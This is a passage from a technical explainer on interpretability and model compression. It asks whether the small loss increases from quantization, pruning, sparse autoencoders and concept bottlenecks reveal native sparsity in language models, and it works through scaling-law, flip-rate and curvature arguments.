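# What small performance costs of bottlenecked architectures reveal about model computation

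## What is a bottleneck, and what could explain a small cost?

A bottleneck in a neural network is any limit on the network's weights, activations or connections that reduces what it can store or transmit. Engineers impose bottlenecks to make models cheaper to run, for instance by rounding each weight to a few bits or by deleting most of the weights. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use bottlenecks to make a network's internal state easier to read. A person has some hope of reading a state that consists, at each step, of a handful of codes from a fixed list or a score for each of a set of named concepts, and much less hope of reading thousands of decimal numbers.

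Both groups repeatedly find that a network with a bottleneck often predicts only slightly worse than an unconstrained one. Perhaps the unconstrained network was already computing in a sparse or discrete way, and the bottleneck removed only what the computation didn't need. But the bottleneck may also have been less restrictive than it appeared, training may have produced a different computation to fit it, or the information may have bypassed it. Anyone who wants to apply an explanation of a constrained network to an unconstrained one needs to know which of these happened.

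### Transformers in brief

Most of the evidence comes from language models with the transformer architecture. A language model takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that it keeps from one input to the next, so that the token that really came next gets more probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the cross-entropy loss:

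L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the correct token xᵢ, given everything before it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats, and at a probability of 0.1 the loss is 2.30 nats. Researchers usually report the performance cost of a bottleneck as an increase in the loss.

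Activations, unlike weights, are the numbers that the network computes afresh for each input. The central ones in a transformer make up the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. It starts as a vector standing for the token itself, and every layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this additive picture a starting point for analysis, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it out as a sum. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream after layer ℓ is

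h_ℓ = h₀ + Σ (Attnₖ + MLPₖ), for k from 1 to ℓ

In the bracket, Attn is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, which carry information between positions. Each head computes how relevant the other available positions are to the current one, takes a weighted average of vectors computed from them, and adds the result to the stream. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, which processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each neuron (classically ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero), and projects the result back down. Because each component adds to the stream rather than overwriting it, limiting the output of one head or MLP does not change what was already there. The limit still affects later layers, since they compute their own terms from the stream that reaches them.

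### Superposition

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret. A popular explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions for them.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in a case small enough to draw. They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

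The scheme works only if features that interfere with each other are rarely active together. Suppose each direction has length one. When a single feature is active, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along its two neighbours, and −0.81 along the remaining two. A ReLU removes the negative readings and a small negative offset removes the 0.31s, so only the correct feature remains. But when two features that are not neighbours are active together, the reading along each is only 0.19, while the reading along the inactive feature between them is 0.62, so the network recovers the wrong feature.

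Based on results like this, Elhage, Hume and colleagues conjectured that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". If they are right, a vector that looks dense is a combination of a few active features, which a sparse bottleneck could recover. Sparse autoencoders rest on the same idea. They are separately trained networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. They note that neurons can respond to several things even when there are enough neurons to give every feature its own.

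### Where the limit falls, and when

A bottleneck can limit a network's weights, activations or connections. A limit on weights might round each one to a few bits, or force a weight matrix to be low-rank, meaning the product of two much thinner matrices. A limit on activations restricts what a layer can pass on. For example, *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) replaces a layer's output with the sum of a few vectors from a learned list. A limit on connections removes links between parts of the network. This overlaps with limiting weights, since a weight of zero is a missing connection. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron connects to only a few entries of the residual stream.

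Bottlenecks also differ in when they are added, and this matters more for what a result can show. In a frozen test, researchers add the bottleneck to a trained network and leave its other weights unchanged. They can instead keep training the network after adding the bottleneck, as Tamkin and colleagues did with their codebooks. Or they can include the bottleneck during the network's initial training. Gao and colleagues gradually tightened theirs while training from scratch, and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a layer of named concepts into their models before pretraining.

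If a network still predicts well when a bottleneck is added and its original weights are frozen, that is evidence about the original network. Further training changes the weights, so good performance afterward shows only that some network can satisfy the bottleneck and still predict well, and that training can find it. It doesn't show that the original network already worked this way.

The gap between the two matters because models that perform about equally well can organise their work very differently. Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one of comparable pretraining loss on 20 simple Python tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could do the job. These sets were roughly 16 times smaller in the sparse model. Madsen and colleagues rely on this freedom in how a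 network can organise its work. They put their concepts in from the beginning because, in their view, finetuning restructures existing representations, while pretraining shapes them from the start.

A failed frozen test is harder to interpret. In the pentagon example, usually no more than one of the five features is active, so the network is very sparse in terms of features. Yet deleting one of its two dimensions would scramble nearly everything. A large cost may therefore mean that the bottleneck cuts across the directions in which the network is sparse, rather than that the network isn't sparse.

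### From tolerance to structure

The inference in question is that if a network works under a constraint, its computation already had the form the constraint imposes. This inference is strongest when the network's weights are frozen, the bottleneck is tight with no path around it, and the loss barely changes. If the network depended on fine gradations in its activations, or on thousands of small contributions acting together, the bottleneck should have severely damaged its performance. The network had no chance to learn a workaround, so whatever it needed must have been in the part that got through.

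Superposition gives a reason to expect such a result, and work on pruning (removing parts of a network) seems to point the same way. *Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a model can skip over 80% of its attention heads and 95% of its MLP neurons on a given input with minimal damage. It also notes that much of the pruning literature starts from the hypothesis that the real computation is sparse. However, the paper's own measurements on 13 unmodified models mostly came out dense, which is a reason not to take that hypothesis for granted.

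In practice, people often draw the inference from weaker evidence than the ideal frozen test. The researchers who introduced codebook features on the Stanford AI Lab blog asked how language models could function with such an extreme bottleneck at every layer. They wrote that this implied that the models' computation, "given the right architecture and training setup", "may be sparse and discrete in understandable ways".

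The condition narrows the claim from language models in general to what language models can become when trained with codebooks, which the experiments support much more directly. The post also describes the method as "refactoring", which in programming means reorganising code without changing what it does. That description is fair if the finetuned network has kept its predictions and changed its internal arrangement, but then the new arrangement is poor evidence about the old one.

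### Five explanations for a small cost

Native sparsity is the hypothesis that the unconstrained network already uses only a few of its parts for any one input. Those parts may differ from input to input, so native sparsity doesn't imply that most of the network could be permanently removed.

Slack means that the bottleneck still allows more than the task needs, which can be true even of a bottleneck that sounds severe. Tamkin and colleagues calculate that a choice of eight codes from a list of 10,000 carries 91 bits, compared with 16,384 for a vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each. Those 91 bits still allow about 10²⁷ possible messages at each use. A network could perform well with that many messages even if it had not computed in discrete steps beforehand.

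Adaptation means that training under the bottleneck made the network compute in a new way that suits the bottleneck. The 16-fold difference that Gao and colleagues measured shows how much a network trained under a constraint can differ from its unconstrained counterpart.

Bypass means that information travels along a path that the bottleneck does not constrain. The residual stream makes this easy in transformers. Tamkin and colleagues placed their codebooks so as to leave the stream intact, because deep networks train better that way. Anything already in the stream can therefore pass a codebook unaltered. Anthropic's work on *softmax linear units*, a change to the function that neurons apply, hints at something similar. More neurons matched recognisable concepts, with little or no loss in performance, but the researchers found some evidence that the change made other features harder to understand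 by "hiding" them.

Leakage occurs when a variable in the bottleneck carries other information in addition to what its label describes. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace it to the usual training objective for models with named concepts. The objective rewards a variable z for predicting its concept c, which raises the mutual information I(Z; C), a measure of how much z reveals about c. But nothing in the objective lowers I(Z; X | C), the further information that z holds about the input x once c is known. They point out that, in the worst case, z could encode the whole input and still meet the objective.

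These explanations lead to different expectations about what further experiments would find.

| Explanation | Frozen test | Retraining | Unfamiliar inputs | Interventions on the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native sparsity | Small cost, if the bottleneck keeps the parts in use | Little left to recover | Constrained and original networks still agree | Edits have matching effects in the original |
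| Slack | Small cost until the limit binds, then a steep rise | Little to recover before that point | Agreement can fail where inputs need the lost capacity | Edits can work, but single codes need not have separate meanings |
| Adaptation | Large cost | Most of the cost disappears | Retrained network may err on different inputs from the original | Edits work in the retrained network and need not carry over |
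| Bypass | Small cost until someone closes the other path | Cost falls as more information moves to the open path | Bottleneck's contents predict behaviour poorly | Weak effects on the output |
| Leakage | Cost rises if each variable keeps only what its label names | Cost falls as variables take on extra information | Labels mislead where the extra information and the concept come apart | Edits change more than the label names |

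The entries are tendencies, and a single column is rarely enough to identify the explanation. For example, native sparsity and slack both predict little performance loss in the frozen test. One way to separate them is to test whether the surviving parts were necessary as well as sufficient. Kervadec and colleagues test sufficiency by keeping a subset of a model's internal connections and checking whether the output survives. They also delete only that subset and measure the damage, because a network with spare capacity might contain another subset that works equally well. Gao and colleagues ran both tests on their sparse models. The small sets of parts could do each task alone, and removing them severely harmed performance.

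Testing on unfamiliar inputs can also help distinguish slack from native simplicity. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to ten deep. With the weights frozen, they then reduced the number of dimensions in the vectors that determine where a second-layer attention head attends. Four dimensions were enough to reproduce nearly 100% of the original predictions on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original network was still almost perfect, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably from the original's. The discarded dimensions therefore mattered on new patterns but hardly at all on familiar ones, which looks much more like slack than native simplicity.

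In a different simplification, Friedman and colleagues made the head put all its weight on the single highest-scoring position. The simplified network did slightly better than the original on strings nested more deeply than any in training. This is still a mismatch if the aim is to learn what the original does. These were tiny networks trained on an artificial language, but larger models trained on computer code also showed gaps between the original and simplified versions, and the gaps seemed wider on predictions that required a precise algorithm.

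An intervention on a variable can work as predicted even when the variable's label is incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labeled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Their method can predict exactly how editing that variable will change the output, but the label doesn't fully describe what the edit changed. So a successful edit is good evidence that the variable affects the output, but rather weak evidence that its label is right. Almudévar and colleagues similarly object that, in concept models generally, turning up one variable to "switch on" a concept may alter whatever else the variable holds.

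All five explanations could contribute to the same small drop in performance. Native sparsity concerns the original network, slack concerns the fit between bottleneck and task, adaptation concerns the effect of training, and bypass and leakage concern the routes that information takes. For example, the models of Madsen and colleagues are designed to adapt to the bottleneck, since the concept layer is present throughout pretraining. They also have an acknowledged path around the labels, because the score for each possible output token is a sum of contributions from the concepts plus a remainder that belongs to no concept. Reporting the remainder makes that path measurable, but detecting leakage within a concept variable requires a separate check on whether the label describes what the variable encodes.

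## How small is a small performance cost?

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to train an existing language model further so that it uses very few of its attention connections. In OLMo, an open language model, the method left 0.44% of the connections active and raised the loss from 2.25 nats to about 2.29. A rise of 0.04 nats looks negligible. It means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens fell from about 10.5% to 10.1%.

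Average loss is only one way to measure a performance cost. Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions that a model gets right. Agreement measures how often the constrained model gives the same answer as the original, whether or not that answer is right. Researchers can also look separately at rare cases, which barely affect an average. A bottleneck can look harmless on one of these measures and damaging on another. The 0.04 nats would also look different in other units.

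### From loss to compute

Language models improve slowly as developers spend more compute (arithmetic operations) on training them, so a small difference in loss can stand for a lot of compute. Over a limited range, the loss roughly follows a power law:

L = aC^(−α)

Here C is the training compute, a is a constant, and α sets how fast the loss falls. Let L₀ be the original model's loss and C₀ its compute. Let L₁ be the loss with the bottleneck, and C₁ the compute at which an ordinary model would have that same loss. Dividing one equation by the other removes a:

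L₁/L₀ = (C₁/C₀)^(−α), so C₁/C₀ = (L₀/L₁)^(1/α)

Madsen and colleagues fitted α = 0.060 to their autoregressive baseline, a series of ordinary transformers without a concept layer. They trained these on web text with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations. With that exponent, 1/α is about 16.7, and OLMo's figures give

C₁/C₀ = (2.25/2.29)^16.7 ≈ 0.75

So a rise of less than 2% in the loss is equivalent to training with about a quarter less compute. The sparse training kept OLMo within 0.01 nats of its target, and that small tolerance alone lets the estimated reduction in compute range from 20% to 31%.

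The formula has a more serious problem, which is that it lets the loss fall to zero with enough compute. Real text is never fully predictable. A common refinement adds an irreducible loss L∞ that no amount of training removes:

L = L∞ + aC^(−α), so C₁/C₀ = ((L₀ − L∞)/(L₁ − L∞))^(1/α)

In a separate fit, Madsen and colleagues estimated L∞ at 1.857 nats for the same baseline. If that held for OLMo, training could affect only 0.393 of its 2.25 nats, and an extra 0.04 nats would increase that part by 10%.

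A curve that levels off at L∞ = 1.857 needs a larger exponent than the plain power law's α = 0.060 to fall as steeply over the range of the data. If the two curves are equally steep where the loss is 3 nats, the new exponent is 0.060 × 3/(3 − 1.857), or about 0.157, and the bottleneck raises the loss as much as training with about 46% less compute would. Keeping α = 0.060 in the new formula would wrongly give 80%, because it mixes parameters from two incompatible fits. Madsen and colleagues' 90% interval for L∞, about 1.52 to 1.93, gives a range of 36% to 50% less compute.

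These numbers show how much the result depends on the assumed curve. They are not estimates for OLMo, because the exponent comes from different models trained on different data. The curve with the irreducible term is somewhat better supported. When Madsen and colleagues used small models to predict the loss of their 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, the plain power law was off by 0.47 nats and the version with the irreducible term by 0.11.

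### What a sparse dictionary costs

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used this kind of conversion in a frozen test of GPT-4. They trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the network, then ran GPT-4 with the dictionary's reconstruction in place of the stream. The resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Because the reconstruction replaced the whole stream at that layer, no information could bypass the dictionary and make the performance drop look smaller than it was.

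On an older measure, the same dictionary scores 98.2%. The measure is "loss recovered", for which *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the formula:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_dictionary)/(L_zero − L_original)

L_zero is the loss after replacing the activation with zeros. Zeroing the residual stream removes nearly everything the model has computed so far, so L_zero is very high and even a poor reconstruction scores well. Suppose the original loss is 2 nats and zeroing raises it to 12. A reconstruction that scores 98.2% still raises the loss by 0.18 nats. Under the plain power law above, that increase is equivalent to using about three-quarters less compute.

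The GPT-4 result leaves open how much of the model's computation is natively sparse. A model with a tenth of GPT-4's compute is still capable, so the sparse features captured much of what the later layers use. Part of the shortfall may come from a dictionary that was too small, since Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. But their error curves also fitted much better when the fit included a minimum error that extra features would not remove. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or plain noise, that a sparse sum doesn't capture.

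Later papers mostly report results in other units. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports loss recovered of roughly 97% to 99% for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with dictionaries of about 64,000 features. One dictionary trained on 5 million samples scored 98.4%, and a comparable one trained on 500 million scored 98.9%. The first leaves 1.6% unrecovered, about 45% more than the 1.1% left by the second. The paper also warns that dictionaries with similar effects on the model need not contain the same features.

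Some of the drop in performance comes from how researchers train dictionaries, and has little to do with whether the activations are sparse. The usual training objective rewards an accurate copy of the activation, regardless of which errors affect the model's predictions. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) added a short final stage that also rewards matching the original model's output probabilities. This stage used 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical training run, and cut the rise in loss by 20% to 50%. Google DeepMind used a version of the method on a few of its dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, as McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gemma Scope 2*. However, Karvonen's dictionaries improved on some interpretability tests and got worse on others.

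Reconstruction accuracy is a poor substitute for the loss. Researchers usually report it as the share of the activations' variance that the dictionary explains. In many models, a few huge values put nearly all of the variance along a single direction, so a dictionary can score well by reproducing that direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance in the other directions. They then removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction. With the same number of active features, the new dictionaries degraded the models by up to 44% less. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that allowing more active features in dictionaries for Qwen3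 models barely changed the variance explained but generally brought the models' performance closer to the original.

### Same accuracy, different answers

A model can lose some correct answers, gain others and keep the same accuracy. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, measured how often this happens when engineers round a model's numbers to fewer bits. They applied six rounding schemes, without retraining, to chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families with 6 to 70 billion parameters. They compared each rounded model with its 16-bit original on seven benchmarks.

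Accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including those would have raised it by 43% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Only one scheme, which rounded the weights to 8 bits and left the activations at 16, caused almost no flips.

The gains nearly cancel the losses, even though each question has three wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the margin between the model's two most probable options. Rounding adds a little noise to the probabilities, which changes an answer most easily when that margin is small. On MMLU, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2%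 of its wrong ones.

If the original model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, then at those rates the rounded model loses 30 of the right answers and changes 53 of the wrong ones. If a third of those 53 land on the correct option by luck, it gains 18. Accuracy falls by only 1.2 points, though 48 answers have switched between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues note that the lucky share is typically above a third, because the remaining options aren't equally likely, so the gains and losses are even closer. *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (2024) had raised a similar concern about deleting layers. Pruned models correctly answered a considerable number of questions that the original had got wrong, perhaps by guessing, so their accuracy overstated how much of the original had survived.

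Flips are good evidence that a compressed model is not a drop-in replacement for the original, but weaker evidence that it works differently inside, because a little noise can flip a near-tie even if every mechanism is intact. A flip on a question that the original answered with a wide margin would be much stronger evidence of an internal difference.

Average loss can conceal changes in the same way. Suppose the original gives two correct tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the compressed model gives them 0.4 and 0.625. The loss is identical, because 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.5 × 0.5. Dutta and colleagues plotted the change in log-probability token by token, and it looked roughly like symmetric noise, which averages out. They recommend also reporting the KL divergence, which compares the full set of probabilities from the two models:

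D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)), summed over every possible next token v

Here p is the original model's distribution and q is the compressed model's. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it is never negative, so a change on one token can't offset a change on another. On MMLU, its rank correlation with the number of flips was 0.98.

Flips were more common where the model had to write out several steps. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 12% to 30% of answers flipped under 8-bit and 4-bit versions of one method. On open-ended questions judged by GPT-4, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 7.4 to 7.0 out of ten at 4 bits, though its MMLU accuracy stayed within 1%. I would not rely heavily on that last result, since the 13-billion-parameter model's score rose by 0.3 under the same rounding. Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains to noise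 in GPT-4's judgments.

### Uneven damage

Flips would be worse if they fell repeatedly on the same kinds of input than if they were scattered at random. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* that the damage to image classifiers does fall repeatedly on the same kinds of input. They trained 30 networks at each level of compression and compared the groups, because single networks differ by chance. Their largest experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

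For each class, they tested whether its accuracy changed significantly more or less than the overall accuracy. They also counted the images for which the most common prediction among the 30 compressed networks differed from the most common one among the 30 originals.

| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant shift | Images with a changed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
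| 50% of weights removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% of weights removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% of weights removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Rounding to 16-bit floating point | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| Rounding to 8-bit fixed point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

Removing half the weights lowered overall accuracy by less than one point, but the change in accuracy for 170 classes diverged from the average. Some of these classes gained, but the typical loss was far larger than the typical gain. Removing 90% of the weights changed the usual prediction on about a tenth of the test images.

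Hooker and colleagues used a 5% significance threshold, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass it by chance, and the 58 classes under 16-bit rounding are hardly more than that. Differences between training runs probably account for many of the 2,019 changed images in the same row. The heavy-pruning results are well above the levels expected from chance and from differences between runs. The networks were rounded after training but pruned during it, so the pruned networks had a chance to adapt and still lost more.

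The affected images were hard even for uncompressed networks, which got only 40% of them right, against 77% of the full test set. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of affected and unaffected images. The affected ones were more likely to need a fine distinction between similar classes (44% against 9%) and to show several objects (59% against 40%). But they were also more likely to have a wrong or inadequate label (20% against 9%). So the compressed networks lost some ability to distinguish similar classes, such as rock crabs and fiddler crabs, but part of the measured loss was a failure to reproduce dubious labels.

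### When few tokens need a mechanism

Language models process far more easy tokens than hard ones, and this makes average loss especially forgiving. Suppose a model has a mechanism for closing brackets that opened many lines earlier, and that one token in a thousand depends on it. With the mechanism, the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9. A bottleneck destroys the mechanism completely, and the probability falls to 0.001. Then:

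Extra loss on each affected token = ln(0.9/0.001) ≈ 6.8 nats

Rise in average loss = 0.001 × 6.8 ≈ 0.007 nats

The model has lost the ability entirely, but its average loss has risen by much less than the 0.04 nats given at the start of this section. An increase of 0.04 nats could result from the same failure on one token in every 170, with no change on the other tokens.

Converting a loss increase to compute shows how large it is, but not which abilities the model lost. Starting from 2.25 nats, the plain power law equates an increase of 0.007 nats with about 5% less compute. But a model trained with 5% less compute would most likely be slightly worse at many things and still able to close brackets. To find out whether a bottleneck has removed a particular mechanism, researchers have to measure the loss on tokens whose prediction depends on it.

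### Long outputs

Modern reasoning models write thousands of tokens before answering, so a change that affects few tokens has many chances to matter. Mild rounding still seems safe. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found that models with 4-bit weights, or with everything at 8 bits, wrote answers about as long as the original models' answers. With 3-bit weights, or everything at 4 bits, they tended to write more, and the smallest models were affected most.

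Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, studied what goes wrong. Their most extreme case is a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Rounding its weights to 3 bits with a method called AWQ cut its accuracy on 500 competition-style mathematics problems from 85.6% to 47.0% and increased the average length of its reasoning from 5,200 tokens to 23,400.

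In 139 of its 265 failures (52%), the model reached the right answer along the way but failed to settle on it, which suggests that these failures were not caused by forgetting how to do the mathematics. The original model did this in only 19 of its 72 failures (26%). To find where the two models differed, Lotfi and colleagues gave both the same text and measured the KL divergence between their predictions at each token. The divergence was greatest around words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", where the original model's predictions were already uncertain, and smallest on mathematical symbols. This resembles the near-ties behind the answer flips, except that here one changed word can lead to thousands of tokens of needless rechecking.

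They then tested the diagnosis by making 50 hesitation words slightly less probable, without changing the rounded weights. That reduced this kind of error in the 3-bit model by up to 58% and raised its accuracy by up to 14.2%. Penalising random words did not reduce these errors. So rounding had destroyed less of the network's ability than the drop in accuracy suggested.

A similar failure occurs in some models with a recurrent state, a fixed-size memory that they update at every token. *STEPQuant* (2026) reports that uniformly rounding this state to 4 bits made a Kimi model write about 63,000 tokens per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition, close to the limit of 65,536. The model solved almost none of the problems. A rounding scheme designed around when and where errors matter kept outputs near their original length, so the number of bits alone did not determine the damage.

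The opposite error is also possible, because a model can keep its accuracy while its reasoning gets worse. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) examined methods that save memory by compressing the stored record of earlier tokens that attention uses. The best methods recovered many of the final answers, but most of their correct answers came with invalid or incomplete reasoning. One method even scored slightly above the uncompressed model on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, although its reasoning broke down. The uncompressed model also often guessed on that test, so compression wasn't the only cause. The paper calls accuracy an "asymmetric diagnostic" because a collapse in accuracy reveals damage, but a stable score can't rule it out.

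## What does it show when weights can be rounded or made low-rank?

Engineers usually store each weight of a language model in 16 bits, but they can often cut that to 4 bits without retraining and lose little performance. They can also replace some weight matrices with low-rank ones. Both changes restrict the weights but not the activations, so a small drop in performance is evidence about how precisely the weights have to be set. A claim about how the network computes needs further argument.

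### Rounding step by step

Rounding numbers to fewer bits, or quantization, starts with a scale. A signed 4-bit integer can take 16 values, from −8 to 7. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, use the simplest method, which picks a scale s so that the largest weight lands at the end of the range:

q = round(w/s), ŵ = s·q

The computer stores the integer q and uses ŵ in place of the weight w. If the largest weight is 0.7, s is 0.1 and a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. But if a single weight in the same matrix is 7, s is 1 and every weight smaller than 0.5 in magnitude, including 0.234, becomes zero.

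Much of the engineering deals with such outliers. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) lists remedies that include giving each group of typically 128 weights its own scale and treating the outliers separately. NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, also uses a separate scale for each small block, and it spaces its levels more closely near zero, where most weights lie.

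Engineers can round a model's weights after or during training. Popular methods for rounding after training, such as GPTQ and AWQ, run some sample text through the model and are designed to preserve each layer's outputs rather than its weights. In quantization-aware training, the model makes its predictions with rounded weights from early on, so training can adjust the weights to the rounding. Low-precision training also rounds the activations, which makes the arithmetic more efficient. Only rounding after training tests a network that has not adapted to rounding.

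To see how large the errors are, suppose a neuron's weights have a standard deviation of σ, and 16 evenly spaced levels cover six standard deviations, from −3σ to 3σ. The levels are 6σ/15 = 0.4σ apart. The error on a weight is then about equally likely to be anything from −0.2σ to 0.2σ, which gives it a standard deviation of

0.4σ/√12 ≈ 0.115σ

An error of 11.5% in each weight can produce a much smaller percentage error in a neuron's output, because the neuron adds up many products of weights and inputs. Suppose k inputs all have size x, their weights have size σ, and training has given each weight the same sign as its input. The products add up to kσx. The rounding errors have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is typically about 0.115σx√k. As a share of the output, the error is 0.115/√k, which is 11.5% for one input, 1.2% for 100 inputs and 0.2% for 4,096.

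If the weights had no relation to the input, the products would mostly cancel, as the rounding errors do, and the error would stay at 11.5% for any number of inputs. Learned weights fall somewhere in between. Rounding does little harm where the weights align with the input, because the rounding errors don't align with it.

### Errors inside a trained network

Each layer also receives the errors of the layers before it, and these could easily accumulate. To study this, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, rounded the attention and MLP weights of Qwen3-32B to the nearest NVFP4 value, without retraining or using sample text. The loss rose by 0.02 to 0.04 nats on three text collections, and average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by 0.43 points, although the most probable token changed at 8% to 13% of positions.

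The network tolerates rounding mostly because of something it acquires in training, rather than because the rounded weights are very close to the originals. Chen and colleagues also rounded a randomly initialised version of the network. The relative error in its weights was nearly the same, but the error in its final residual stream was 5.5 times larger.

A large part of the explanation is that the layers' errors partly cancel. When a layer of the trained network received an input containing an error, it tended to produce a new error that pointed partly the opposite way. Over the first 48 of the 64 layers, this cancelled about half of the squared error that the layers would otherwise have added. When Chen and colleagues removed the opposing part of the new errors in 32 middle layers, while keeping each layer's new error the same size, the relative error at the end nearly tripled.

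The correction was only partial. Averaged over the three datasets, the error in the final residual stream was still about a quarter of the stream's length. The correction is therefore not clear evidence of discrete computation, although a network that stored discrete codes might also correct small errors, as digital circuits do by pulling each voltage back to one of two levels.

The predictions changed little after rounding, partly because of geometry. Rounding turned the vector from which the model computes its predictions by about 12.5° on average, but it changed the angle between that vector and a typical token's output weights by only 0.16°. In a space with thousands of dimensions, an arbitrary direction is almost perpendicular to any particular token's output weights, so turning the vector that way barely moves it toward or away from them. This would be true whether or not the vector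 held a discrete code.

### Damage and curvature

A standard approximation predicts how much a small change to the weights will cost. Let δ be the list of changes to all the weights w. Then

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g holds the slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and H, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives, which describe how the loss curves. At the bottom of a valley the slopes are zero, which leaves

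ΔL ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

In a direction with curvature h, a shift of size t raises the loss by ½ht². A shift of 0.1 raises it by 0.05 nats if the curvature is 10, and by 0.000005 nats if it is 0.001. Large changes to a network's weights can therefore have little effect on the loss, as long as they fall mostly in directions where the loss is flat. Pruning methods use the same estimate, treating the deletion of a weight as a shift of minus its value.

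If rounding errors are independent and the levels are s apart, each error has a variance of s²/12, and the expected damage is

ΔL ≈ s² tr(H)/24

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the curvatures. Removing one bit roughly doubles s, so it should roughly quadruple the damage. Kumar and colleagues likewise found that damage grows exponentially as bits are removed. Their fitted constant corresponds to a factor of about 5.4 per bit, which is somewhat steeper. That is unsurprising, since at 3 bits the errors are probably too large for a second-order estimate.

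A minimum where most curvatures are small is called flat. In the 1990s Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber connected flatness to description length, the number of bits it takes to write a model down. If the loss may rise by ε, the weights can be off by √(2ε/h) in a direction with curvature h. Locating them that precisely within a range R takes about

log₂(R/√(2ε/h)) = ½ log₂(R²h/2ε) bits

so every fourfold drop in curvature saves one bit. On this view, a model that survives rounding is one with a short description, and it is natural to think of it as simple.

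### Flatness depends on how the weights are written

One problem is that the curvature of the loss can change even when the network's function stays the same. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two positive weights, first b and then a, and that the input and the correct output are both 1, so the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The settings a = b = 1 and a = 0.1, b = 10 give the same function. But the trace of the Hessian is a² + b² wherever ab = 1, so it is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second. The same rescaling works in any ReLU network, because one can multiply the weights going into a neuron by ten and divide those coming out by ten.

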